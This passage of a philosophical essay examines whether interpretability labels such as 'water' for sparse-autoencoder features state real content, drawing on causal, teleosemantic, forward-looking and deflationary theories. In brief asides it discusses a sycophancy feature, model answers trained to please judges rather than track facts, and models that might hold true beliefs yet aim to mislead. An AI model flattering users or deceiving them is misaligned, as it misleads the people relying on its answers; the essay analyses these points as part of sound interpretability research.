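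Vec2vec matches lists in one model with lists in another. If a similar method worked for features, it might match W with a feature in a different model, but we couldn't learn from the match what either feature is about. Similarly, someone with two street plans that have no names on them may be able to line them up perfectly without knowing which town they show.

If one plan has street names, we can copy them to the other. Jha and colleagues did something like this to extract information from the lists for medical records. They translated the lists into the space of a model they could run themselves, gave that model the names of diseases, and looked for the closest matches. The translation relied on geometry, but the connection to diseases came from the English words they put into the second model.

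In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (July 2026), Landau and Keren criticised the Platonic representation hypothesis along these lines. They argue that similarity between models doesn't determine what the models represent, because it can't distinguish a correct representation from an error or from something that merely tends to accompany the right content. If W and its counterpart in another model are both sometimes active on gin, they might both be misrepresenting gin as water, or they might both represent a broader class of liquids. The models would match equally well either way. The evidence is also compatible with the weaker explanation that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

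Landau and Keren also report a technical objection by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who point out that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the original signs of agreement disappeared, though more modest, local similarities remained. Chance can't explain how vec2vec finds the right passage among thousands, so some shared structure is real. But Landau and Keren's main argument would apply even if the match were perfect.

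### Tying the structure down

We can exclude most of the absurd interpretations by looking at the texts. R is active on passages about rivers, not violins or Spain. If a feature has to represent something that fits the passages that activate it, very few permutations remain.

This requirement isn't structural, however, because it connects each feature to particular strings of letters, and connects those strings to rivers and liquids through what English speakers mean by them. Newman similarly concluded that Russell's theory could have substantial content about the world only if we know at least one relation directly.

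Once we know what some features represent, structure can help us identify others. Suppose we already know that R represents rivers, that T represents thirst, and that X is the relation of tending to occur together. W must then represent something that tends to occur with both rivers and thirst. Water does, whereas boats go with rivers but not especially with thirst, and salted peanuts go with thirst but not with rivers. This is the detective's method again, and it works because some of the terms already refer to something.

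In the first test case, the labels' structure isn't enough to fix what W represents. Clear, drinkable liquid is associated with both rivers and thirst, so it fits as well as water does. Features for seawater and gin would add more structure, but W's mixed activity on those subjects is what caused the difficulty. If X is the relation of tending to appear in the same passages, the words "water", "river" and "thirst" also satisfy the Ramsey sentence as well as the things themselves do.

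Lewis's constraint might settle part of this case. Water is a single substance, while clear, drinkable liquids have little in common chemically, so naturalness favours "water" when the two labels fit about equally well. But many features, such as the one that responded to "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, plainly don't follow nature's divisions. A network trained on what people write might group liquids by whether people can drink them, and the structure of the features gives us no reason to think that W's content follows chemistry instead.

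In the Twin Earth case, the two networks have the same Ramsey sentence, and any geometric comparison will match them perfectly. H₂O and XYZ satisfy the sentence equally well and are equally natural. Lewis holds that a term with two equally good candidates refers equally to both, so W would represent both liquids on both planets. He also allows descriptions that mention the speaker's surroundings, such as "abundant on this planet", and these would separate the two liquids. But which planet a network belongs to isn't part of its structure. The texts that activate W are also the same, letter for letter. The networks differ only in which planet's writers produced those texts and which liquid those writers drank.

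## Can causes or training history fix what a feature represents?

The two Twin Earth networks are identical inside, so if their W features differ in content, something outside the networks must explain why. The obvious candidates are what activates W and how the networks were trained. A theory that relies on either must also explain how W can misrepresent, since a representation that fits everything that activates it can never be wrong.

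### What reliably causes W

On the simplest causal view, W represents whatever its activity carries information about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines this kind of information by probabilities. A state R carries information about a condition C if

P(C | R) ≠ P(C)

which means that finding R makes C more likely or less likely than it was before. Suppose 2% of all passages are about water, but 80% of those that activate W are. W then carries information about water. But it also carries information about thirst, clear liquids, the word "water" and whether a passage comes from a travel guide. Shea therefore treats information as only one ingredient of content.

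We might try choosing the condition that W indicates most reliably. However, for any two conditions C and D,

P(C or D | R) ≥ P(C | R)

If another 15% of the passages that activate W are about gin and not water, W indicates "water or gin" with 95% reliability, which is higher than for "water" alone. Adding everything else that activates W to the description would raise the figure to 100%, and W could never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a list joined by "or"). In an example from Landau and Keren, a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs usually set off. We want to say that this state misrepresents the horse as a dog, but a theory based on correlation alone can equally treat it as correctly representing "a dog or a badly lit horse".

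Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes Fred Dretske's early answer that a state represents whatever it was perfectly correlated with while the system was learning, so mistakes can happen only afterwards. But real learners make mistakes while they learn, and if we relax the requirement to allow for that, many conditions qualify again. A network's training has a definite end, which an animal's learning may not, but that doesn't help if W was already active on some passages about gin during training.

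Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces to his books of 1987 and 1990. Both cats and pictures of cats cause people to think "cat". Pictures wouldn't cause the thought if cats didn't, but cats would still cause it if pictures didn't. On this account, the thought is about cats because its other causes depend on the connection between cats and the thought.

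Suppose gin passages activate W only because they mention ice and glasses, and those words activate W only because of their connection with water. Then the link from gin to W depends on the link from water to W, and W represents water. If W instead responds to talk of drinking, neither link depends on the other. Researchers could investigate this by weakening the connections through which water passages activate W and checking whether gin passages still activate it.

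The word "water" is harder to exclude, because a model trained only on text encounters the liquid only through words. If English speakers started using "water" for petrol tomorrow, the word would still activate W in the trained model. But if the words in a passage about a lake stopped activating W, the lake could no longer activate it either. The liquid's connection to W therefore seems to depend on the words' connection to W, whereas Fodor's theory requires the reverse. A defender could reply that W also responds to "river", "rain" and "tap", and that all these words came to activate it because they occurred in talk about one liquid. But this reply appeals to training history, and Fodor's theory was supposed to rely on present causal connections.

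Critics have also long objected that the theory assumes the meaning it is supposed to explain. The link between pictures of cats and the thought may depend in this way on the link between cats and the thought only because the thought already means cats.

### What training selected

When burnt toast sets off a kitchen smoke alarm, we call it a false alarm because the alarm's function is to detect fires, even if toast sets it off far more often. Teleosemantics, a family of theories that ground content in function, applies this idea to representations in general. A state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. Functions come from history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. A network has no such ancestors, but training might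 give its features functions, as natural selection gave hearts theirs.

Shea's version starts from what a whole system does. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if it meets two conditions. First, the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, evolution, learning or the organism's own survival has stabilised it, or someone designed the system to produce it.

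Shea illustrates this with a device that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the device's position. Subtracting *r* from a fixed value gives a second quantity, *δ*, which varies with the remaining distance and sets the speed of the wheels. Recharging has kept the device running, so reaching the charger is one of its task functions. The device gets there because *r* correlates with position and *δ* with distance, and these correlations make *r* and *δ* represent position and distance. If noise disturbs *r* and the device stops in the wrong place, *r* has misrepresented the device's position.

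A component usually correlates with many things that could help to explain the system's success. Shea chooses the correlation that explains the success without relying on a further correlation. For example, a cell in a frog's eye fires when a small black thing passes, and the frog snaps at it. The cell's correlation with small black things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small black things are usually flies. Its correlation with flies explains this without that addition, so the cell represents flies, even though the frog can't tell a fly from a pellet. Shea also imagines a frog that breeds in small pools, almost all of them in pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants. Its breeding succeeds if there is a pool, whether or not there is a plant, so the frog represents the location of water.

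For a model trained only to predict the next token, this rule seems to imply that W represents something about the text rather than the liquid. A lake is relevant to predicting the next word only because people who write about lakes use certain words. W's correlation with the topic of the passage, or with the words likely to follow, therefore explains the successful prediction more directly than its correlation with the liquid does.

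### From predicting words to getting the facts right

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model can be about anything beyond other lists of numbers, without relying on an interpreter. They argue that training can give the model's states functions that involve the world. A state must carry information about something in the world, however indirectly, and have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. The published version (2026) keeps both conditions.

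Text meets the information condition because people who live in the world wrote it. For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict tokens, from any ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens. They think the clearest source of ultimate functions is the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states survive this process because they help the model give true answers. Suppose W helps a model answer whether a lake will freeze overnight. The right answer depends on the lake, so W's connection with the liquid now matters to the model's success.

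This argument is a good reason to reject "the word 'water'" for some models, but training rewards the answers that judges prefer, and judges can be wrong. Shea's rule then favours the judges' opinions over the facts, because the facts affect the reward only through those opinions. In one of Shea's own examples, a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, and the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile. By the same reasoning, a model's answers might acquire the function of pleasing judges. This objection is weaker where judges check answers carefully or where the facts determine the reward directly, as when a robot learns by trying to fill a glass.

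Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that predicting text alone can be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations for whether each square was empty or held one player's piece or the other's. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains. Othello has fixed rules and a small, definite set of pieces and positions, whereas ordinary writing about water is much less orderly.

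### Testing for a mistake

Even if W represents a liquid, we still have to choose between "water" and "clear drinkable liquid". Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about determinacy as misguided once we treat a theory of content as a scientific theory. But the choice matters to anyone writing a label, and Shea offers a way to investigate it. If a component represents a condition, strengthening its correlation with that condition should make the system more successful, and weakening the correlation should make it less successful. Shea presents this as fallible evidence, not a definition.

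Researchers could try this on W by making two altered versions of the model. In one, they would turn W off for passages about gin and on for passages about muddy rivers, so that it followed water more closely. In the other, they would turn W on for gin and off for muddy rivers, so that it followed clear, drinkable liquids more closely. They would then compare both versions with the original on tasks like those used in training. If the original made 100 errors, the water version 90 and the drinkable-liquid version 108, this would be evidence that W's activity on gin is a mistake, and no detection score can provide evidence of this kind.

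The result could also be unclear. Later parts of the network may have adjusted to W's activity on gin, so that removing this activity causes new errors. W might also help with several tasks that favour different interpretations of it, such as answering questions about freezing and giving advice about what to drink. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. For instance, there may be no fact about whether the frog's cell represents flies or nutritious flying objects.

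Shea expects more definite contents where a state has many uses or where different components do different jobs. People and animals use the same sense of number to compare many kinds of collections, and only the number of items explains its success with all of them. Similarly, if W helped with questions about boiling, rust, tides and plumbing, "water" would explain more of its success than "clear drinkable liquid".

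Both labels could also be wrong. In a Brains Blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien. Training could favour a state that tracks something useful for prediction but which people have never had a reason to name.

### Where W is heading

Buckner also wants to separate content from what a system can currently tell apart, but bases the standard for mistakes on what the system would later learn. On this forward-looking theory, a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would be likely to make it track better, given its environment. For example, Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her past abilities didn't show whether her idea included tigers. But learning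 about her mistake would lead her to exclude tigers, and Buckner concludes that her idea was already about cats.

The learner doesn't need to know where this process will end. If an animal takes a decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers. When it doesn't find them, it can give more weight to quacking next time. Revisions that reduce such surprises tend to last, and the state settles on something stable in the environment. Buckner thinks this will often be a natural kind, because its members share many features that can be predicted from one another.

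A language model in training also makes predictions and changes in response to its errors, so the theory fits it well. To choose between "water" and "clear drinkable liquid", researchers could continue training and track W's activity. If it faded on gin and grew on muddy rivers, W would have been developing into a detector of water. On this theory, W then has a definite content even if it still misclassifies many passages.

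But the outcome depends on the model's later training data. Geography textbooks might move W towards water, while cocktail recipes might move it towards things people drink. Buckner makes content relative to an environment, but engineers largely choose a model's environment, and they may not have chosen it yet. Shea raises a similar worry about theories that define functions by future benefits, which he thinks leave too many possible outcomes open. He adds that future benefits can't causally explain what a system does now. A text-only model's predictions are also tested only against more text. The stable pattern that W is heading towards might therefore be a pattern of words, and the theory doesn't clearly rule out that W represents the word "water".

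### Reference inherited from writers

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model as a further link in such a chain. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language. Their language shapes the training data, the data shape the model's weights, and the weights shape its activations. If a model refers to anything in this way, its reference is derivative, because it still comes from human contact with the world.

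This is close to Kripke's causal chain, except that Kripke requires each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and nothing in training requires a network to have intentions. A defender could say that training serves the same purpose by making the model's use of a word conform to the writers' use. Three-year-old Ethan referred to the apostle Peter without being able to reflect on reference, which suggests that the required intention can be quite undemanding. But Ethan was using the name to tell his friends about someone, and it is debatable whether a model does anything similar when it continues a text.

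Inheritance explains well how a model's word "water" could refer to the liquid. The writers mostly used the word for the liquid, only occasionally for the word itself, and not for gin. But W is a feature, and no writer ever used it. It is active on "river", "rain" and "thirst" as well as "water", and the writers used each of these words for something different. We could say W inherits its reference from "water" because its activity matches that word best, but that relies on correlation again, with all the problems of the disjunction. Inheritance needs a theory of function to connect W with one word rather than another.

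### Copied, retrained and accidental weights

History raises practical questions for software that it rarely raises for animals. Engineers can copy a network's weights exactly, or change them slightly with further training. We can also imagine a network that gets its weights by pure chance.

Coelho Mollo and Millière call their version of the accidental network a Swamp LLM, after Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. A Swamp LLM is an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. Its W is active on the same passages as the trained model's, and the label "water" gets the same score. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states represent nothing, because they have no causal connection with the world and no history that gives them functions.

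This conclusion may seem hard to believe of two systems that give identical answers, but Shea defends it with an example of two machines that came about by accident. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably brushes them with the edge of its hand. If a knock turns Catcher into something just like Misser, nothing seems to settle whether it is now failing to catch objects or succeeding at brushing them, unless it has some history of learning or benefit. In the same way, nothing would make the accidental W's activity on gin a mistake. Shea limits the argument to simple systems and allows that a complete human duplicate might have thoughts from the beginning. He also thinks that even a simple accidental system would soon acquire functions by learning.

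An ordinary copy is different because its weights result from the original's training. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that an image model built around an existing language model with fixed weights inherits whatever content the language model had. An Earth network copied to a computer on Twin Earth would likewise keep its functions and its links to Earth's writers.

Further training can change a feature's content even when it barely changes the weights. Suppose a company trains a copy of the model to recommend drinks, and W's activity on gin now improves the copy's answers. Over time, W may acquire the function of tracking drinkable liquids. A label that was correct for the original could then be wrong for the copy, even though its score on ordinary passages has hardly changed.

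Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between having content and lacking it, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive performance and content are separate matters. They argue that simple organisms can have states with content, and that content depends on whether training introduces a standard of success that depends on the world. They apply this even to a model that is trained only on text prediction and by luck gets exactly the same weights as a model that also had the later training. The lucky model has whatever content text prediction can provide, but its states lack the content that the same states in the other model got from later training.

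By contrast, on a version of Fodor's theory that counts only present causal connections, the accidental W has the same content as the trained one. On Buckner's theory, an accidental network that was still learning might have content too, because content depends on where correction would lead the network. But if a model's weights never change again, its features are like the states of a frog that would snap at pellets forever, and Buckner denies that such a frog has this kind of content.

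### The glass, the drink and the substance

Suppose a parent points to a glass and says "water". The glass contains a sample of H₂O, which is also a liquid, a drink and something transparent. All of these have the same causal connection with the parent's words, because they are all in the same place. The causal connection alone doesn't settle whether the parent is naming the contents of the glass as a substance, as a drink or as one particular sample. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

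Devitt responds to this problem by conceding that someone naming an animal must at least think of it as an animal. Putnam's account of "water" has a similar element, since the word applies to whatever is the same *liquid* as the samples. In both cases, a description only has to settle what kind of thing the speaker is naming, and the causal connection determines which one it is. The description needn't identify the substance on its own, as "clear drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes" was supposed to do.

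Nobody described W's target while the network was training, but how the network uses W could settle what W represents. If the network treats muddy water, ice and steam as the same stuff for some purposes, and gin as different, it groups samples by substance. If W affects only what the network writes about drinking, the network groups them as drinks. Such a pattern of use can fix the target as the parent's description does, without being a description.

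Some philosophers doubt that any theory of this kind can narrow content far enough. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that neither information nor function is enough to pick out the fine-grained, determinate contents we usually attribute to mental representations. Shea would reply that simple systems don't have contents as fine-grained as our words, so a theory that assigned them such contents would be wrong.

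### Descriptions anchored in contact

Pettit (2004), in *Descriptivism, Rigidified and Anchored*, combines causes and descriptions differently. In his example, adults teach a child the word "blue" by pointing to blue things and contrasting them with things of other colours. For this to work, the child must take the blue things as things that look blue. Each lesson therefore gives the child a belief about a particular thing, that it looks blue, even before the child can put the belief into words.

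A speaker who has learned the word this way can later reflect on the practice and recognise, without further investigation, that blueness is the property that people point to and that makes things look blue in normal conditions. So the speaker has an a priori description of blueness, as Chalmers and Jackson would like. Pettit calls the description anchored because the speaker accepts it as a result of contact with blue things.

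Pettit's account differs from causal descriptivism, where the description merely mentions a causal connection and is therefore available for any word. His account makes a substantive claim about learning, which would be false if people could learn "blue" without coming to believe anything about how blue things look. It also deals with the permutations that exchanged water with gin, since at least some words must get their reference through contact, and others can then be defined in terms of them.

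Pettit offers the account in reply to Stalnaker's complaint that global descriptivism leaves us without direct access to anything. A person who can point to a blue thing and think of *that* property is in a better position than someone who knows it only as whatever plays a certain role. Pettit admits that a theory with this much causation in it may not deserve the name "descriptivism".

Stalnaker places the causal facts entirely in metasemantics. They explain why "water" refers to water, but the word's meaning includes no description of them. He also argues that if the general terms in a description can get their reference without further descriptions, names should be able to as well.

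The disagreement is about what the child's beliefs contribute. Pettit can point to the qua problem. Contact with a blue ball is also contact with a round thing, so the child has to take the ball as blue. A defender of Stalnaker can accept this but say that taking the ball as blue is another psychological fact that helps explain the word's reference and is not part of its meaning. On either account, a description alone does not fix what the word refers to.

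Pettit discusses only language and sets aside the thoughts of animals without it, so applying his account to W requires some care. A text-only model has direct contact with strings of characters, and its training also gives it many descriptions of water. If anchoring requires direct contact, only content about words could be anchored this way, and the model would know the liquid by description. If contact through writers is enough, the liquid can be an anchor too, but the description would have to belong to the model and result from that contact. A researcher's label, written after training, meets neither condition.

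### When a label fixes, reports or guesses

On a simple informational view, researchers measure what activates W, and a sufficiently complete label states its content. That label must include gin and every other stray cause. On a functional view, a label written from activating passages is a guess about what made W useful in training, and performance tests like the one with gin and muddy rivers can provide good evidence for it. On Buckner's view, a label is partly a prediction. On the inheritance view, it is a claim about which of the writers' words W should be matched with.

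None of these labels fixes what W represents, because W would have the same content if nobody had written them. A description can help to fix content if it comes before training. Shea allows that design can give a system functions, and that a person can give a representation its content directly, as when a programmer decides what a database entry stands for. Suppose engineers reserved one unit of a new network, asked people to mark every passage about water, and trained the unit to be active on exactly those passages. The description "about water" would then help to explain why the unit works as it does. If a careless marker included some passages about gin, we could say that the unit had learned a mistake, because the engineers' purpose provides a standard. The features of a sparse autoencoder have no such history, because their directions were learned without labels and people added the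 labels afterwards.

In the first test case, there can be a fact about what W represents, but it depends on details of W's training and use that the case doesn't specify. "Water" is correct if W became established because it helped the model get things right about the liquid, and if following water more closely would have helped more than following clear drinks. If W only helped predict words, a label about the text is better. If W's uses favour neither water nor clear drinks, its content is indeterminate between them, and a researcher who labels it "water" has chosen a convenient summary.

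Theories based on causal origin give the clearest answer in the Twin Earth case. Earth's writers were in contact with H₂O and Twin Earth's with XYZ, so if W inherits its reference from their word "water", it represents a different liquid on each planet. Shea's theory is harder to apply. Before chemistry, it made no difference to the success of any prediction whether the lakes contained H₂O or XYZ, just as it made no difference to the breeding frog whether its pool was in a pitcher plant. That favours one content for both networks, something like the liquid that fills the lakes. But Shea also prefers natural properties in causal explanations, and each liquid's chemical makeup explains why it behaved as the writers described.

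For Buckner, the answer depends on whether the networks keep learning. Once chemists on the two planets publish different formulas, the texts will no longer match, and further training could lead one W towards H₂O and the other towards XYZ. If both networks stop learning in 1750, neither W has forward-looking content, so the label "water" has no such content to describe correctly or incorrectly.

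## Are labels reports of content or an interpreter's tool?

On theories that appeal to causes, training history or later learning, W's content is usually a fact that a label can get right or wrong, but the researcher can sometimes choose whichever label is convenient. Some philosophers think every attribution of content depends partly on the researcher, because what W represents depends both on what W does, which is a matter of fact, and on what the researcher wants to explain.

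### The function and the gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan has developed this view for the sciences of the mind. In *How to think about mental content* (2013), she argues that these sciences identify a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. One of her examples comes from research on how people reach for objects. If *h* is the position of the hand and *t* is the position of the target, the brain can plan the movement by computing

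d = t − h

If a cup is 40 cm ahead and 10 cm to the right, and the hand is 25 cm ahead and 5 cm to the left, the hand has to move 15 cm forwards and 15 cm to the right. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can find the course to the treasure by the same subtraction. So the mathematical function alone doesn't determine whether the numbers stand for hands and cups or for ships and treasure.

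Egan thinks a full explanation also needs the structures and steps that carry out the computation, and facts about the normal environment, such as which outside conditions reliably accompany which internal states. She calls all this the "theory proper" and thinks it is enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Saying that a state represents the cup only adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to understand.

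A gloss still has to fit the facts. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan points out that we can't interpret a system's states as representing share prices unless they track the market. But a state usually tracks several things, and which one we choose for the gloss depends on our purposes. Shea gave a theoretical reason for saying that the frog's cell represents flies. Egan would choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its habitat and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its eyes work, and she doesn't think either is the single correct answer.

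For W, the theory proper would cover its weights, the texts that activate it, its effects on the output, and the connection between those texts and the liquid, while the label "water" would be a gloss.

### Sorting face cells by content

Egan sets two conditions that content must meet to belong to the theory proper. It must be essential, meaning that scientists sort internal states partly by their content and that changing the content would change the system. It must also be naturalistic, meaning that it depends on a relation in nature and not on what scientists find useful to say. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both conditions and argues that the content in a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

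The neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. They used a statistical method to find the combinations of landmarks that varied most from face to face, and kept the top 25 as measures of shape. One of these combined the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 measures described appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. Together, the 50 numbers could describe any face.

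Chang and Tsao generated new faces by choosing the 50 numbers at random, showed them to macaques, and recorded the activity of single cells. From the responses, they worked out how much weight each cell gave to each number. If *x* is the list for a face and *a* is the list of a cell's weights, the cell's response depends on the dot product

a · x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Cells in one region responded mostly to shape, and cells in another responded mostly to appearance. Recordings from about 200 cells were enough for the researchers to accurately reconstruct the face a macaque had seen.

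Heemskerk argues that we can't distinguish the two kinds of cell by their mathematical function, since both compute a dot product. The researchers distinguish them by content, which is shape for one kind and appearance for the other. Someone could reply that different weights make different functions. Heemskerk answers that if we didn't know which aspects of a face the weights correspond to, they would look arbitrary and we couldn't explain how the macaque recognises faces.

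To show that a change in content would change the system, Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat, like a mannequin's, and make distinctive sounds instead. In this scenario, the shape cells come to carry information about the sounds. The macaque would then either stop recognising faces or have to recognise them differently.

Heemskerk also needs a way to narrow down the content without relying on the scientist's purposes. Heemskerk proposes that a cell can represent only what the system can pick up and what later parts of the brain can read from the cell. Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it feeds treat any rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter looking at the recording could tell the colours apart, but the brain couldn't. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could read from the cells. The hypothesis that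 the brain reads them the same way needs more tests.

Even on this account, the claim that the cells represent faces is only a gloss. Chang and Tsao give "shape" a precise technical definition but use "face" in its ordinary sense, and they offer no evidence that the brain reads the ordinary category from these cells.

### Do features pass the same test?

W's activity also depends on a dot product, between an activation and W's encoder weights, and every other feature in the autoencoder works the same way with different weights. But Heemskerk's argument that content is essential is weaker for features than for face cells. Chang and Tsao had to show faces to macaques to find the cells' weights, whereas researchers can read W's weights from a file without mentioning water. Egan can therefore identify W by those weights and treat its connection with water as a fact about the environment.

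The requirement that the system itself can read the content is more useful. Suppose W's activity is usually about 8 on passages about water and 3 on the gin passages that activate it, and later layers respond to W only when its activity exceeds 5. A label that includes gin would get a higher detection score, because the scoring counts any activity. But the label would then include something that researchers can read from W and the network doesn't use. Researchers could check this by switching W off on gin passages and seeing whether later layers change.

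Heemskerk's standard for wording is harder to meet. "Water" is an everyday word, so by this standard it is as much a gloss as "face". A label such as "adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" does better because it is exact and researchers can test it thoroughly. Heemskerk also looks for abilities that deal with the outside world, such as working out whether a lake will freeze. Predicting the next word is less clearly one of these. Some features could meet all these requirements, but most current labels don't, even by the standards of someone who believes in real content.

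### A log of beliefs and goals

A list of topics leaves out much of what safety researchers want to know, whether or not each topic is an interpreter's gloss. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that features for killing and for humans could both be active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, something that can be true or false, isn't enough, because researchers also need to know the model's propositional attitude, meaning how it is related to the proposition, such as by belief or desire. A model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war.

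Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would record a model's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No existing method comes close to this, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

Chalmers approaches the question of what would make a log entry correct through Lewis's 1974 problem of working out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from all the physical facts about that person. For a network, we would start from its structure, weights, activations and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. A complete theory of content would take us from these facts to the network's attitudes, much as an application conditional takes us from a description of a world to what "water" applies to.

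We don't have a theory of what determines a state's content, but Chalmers thinks most proposals rely on the information the state carries, the way the system uses it, or both. Proposals based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and those based on use often leave open which of several contents a state has. Chalmers also expects we may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, some of which could apply even to a thermostat. But a log entry that used these categories would still be a claim about the system.

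### Features that represent nothing

The features that researchers label also differ in kind. Chalmers accepts that many correspond to concepts, such as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others may correspond to propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or to attitudes, such as the model's uncertainty. Some may carry information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret.

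The sycophancy feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may not represent anything. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. If the feature is active because the model is flattering its user, "sycophancy" describes a tendency of the model, just as "fever" describes a patient's condition rather than the patient's thoughts. Researchers could compare the feature's activity when the model flatters a user with its activity when the model reads about a flatterer in a novel. If it were active only in the first case, that would suggest a tendency. The label could then be correct without reporting any content, so it would help to record whether each label is meant to describe content or a tendency.

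### Beliefs from the outside

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The supposition must be much simpler than the alternatives and make accurate predictions across a wide range of possible circumstances.

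*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the view that a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. On the strong version, having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way. On the weaker version, the two always go together, but some prior fact could still make the interpretation correct.

Several interpretations may also explain a model's behaviour equally well. If a model gives a wrong answer, it might have a false belief and want to help, or a true belief and want to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that different attributions might lead to the same predictions in every situation we care about, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. The problem is worse for language models than for animals, because we can safely assume that an animal wants food but know much less about what a model wants,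 if it wants anything.

One way to decide between the two views might be to look inside the model for a state that plays the role of a belief, a desire or an intention. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this approach runs into ecological worries in central cases, and that interpretability research needs to draw on the study of behaviour. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so there is a fact about how well an explanation fits a model. Egan could accept this for causal explanations while denying that it extends to content.

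Interpretationism applies to whole systems. It might show that a model believes the lakes contain water. But W has no behaviour of its own to interpret, so we would still need to work out what W contributes to that belief.

### If "water" is a gloss

If researchers treat W's label as a gloss, they can still make predictions that their measurements support, for example that W will usually be active on passages about rivers and that amplifying it will make the model write about water. But they have to test whether W is active on passages about steam and inactive on passages about gin, because they can't infer either from the word "water" alone.

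A researcher may also replace the label because their purpose has changed, without finding a mistake in it. "Water" might be best for explaining how the model answers questions about freezing, and "clear drinkable liquid" for explaining how it recommends drinks. But if new tests show that W doesn't respond to ice or steam, replacing "water" corrects a mistake. A database of labels would need to record what each label is for, or users couldn't tell a correction from a change of purpose.

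Labels can still be false. Whatever the researcher's purpose, "brain sciences" is a false label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature because the feature doesn't track brain science. Similarly, if a feature reliably predicts deception, a company couldn't make it harmless by relabelling it "storytelling". But if W tracks both water and clear, drinkable liquids well enough for some purpose, choosing one label doesn't make the other false.

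Whether W itself has made a mistake then depends on the task we are explaining. In one of Egan's examples, a visual mechanism that we interpret as detecting edges responds to a shadow in poor light. We say it has mistaken the shadow for an edge, although it has computed the same function as always. Similarly, W's activity on gin is a mistake if we are explaining how the model identifies water, but not if we are explaining how it identifies things to drink.

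### Can a gloss explain anything?

If researchers decide that W represents water after the model has answered "H₂O", and choose this content to suit their purposes, it is hard to see how the content could explain the answer. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, raises a related problem for Egan. Descriptions in terms of content often pick out the right internal causes and predict what a system will do, and a realist can explain this success by saying that the states really have the content. Orlandi adds that being unable to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing.

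Egan replies that the vehicle, not its content, does the causing, and that descriptions in terms of content work because the vehicle reliably tracks something and affects what happens next. A vending machine, for example, accepts a coin because of the coin's size and weight. It is still useful to say that the machine accepts the coin because it is worth a pound, since coins of that size and weight normally are. But if the government withdrew the coin overnight, the machine would still accept it.

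This answers the objection for single events, such as one answer from the model, but less completely for lasting patterns. The coin's value does help explain why the owner keeps the machine running, and W's connection with water may help explain why training preserved W. Egan can include that connection among the facts about the environment. If a single connection explains W's success, it matters little to someone writing a label whether we call it "content" or "an environmental fact". If several explain it equally well, Egan's account is more accurate, because choosing one of them adds nothing to the explanation.

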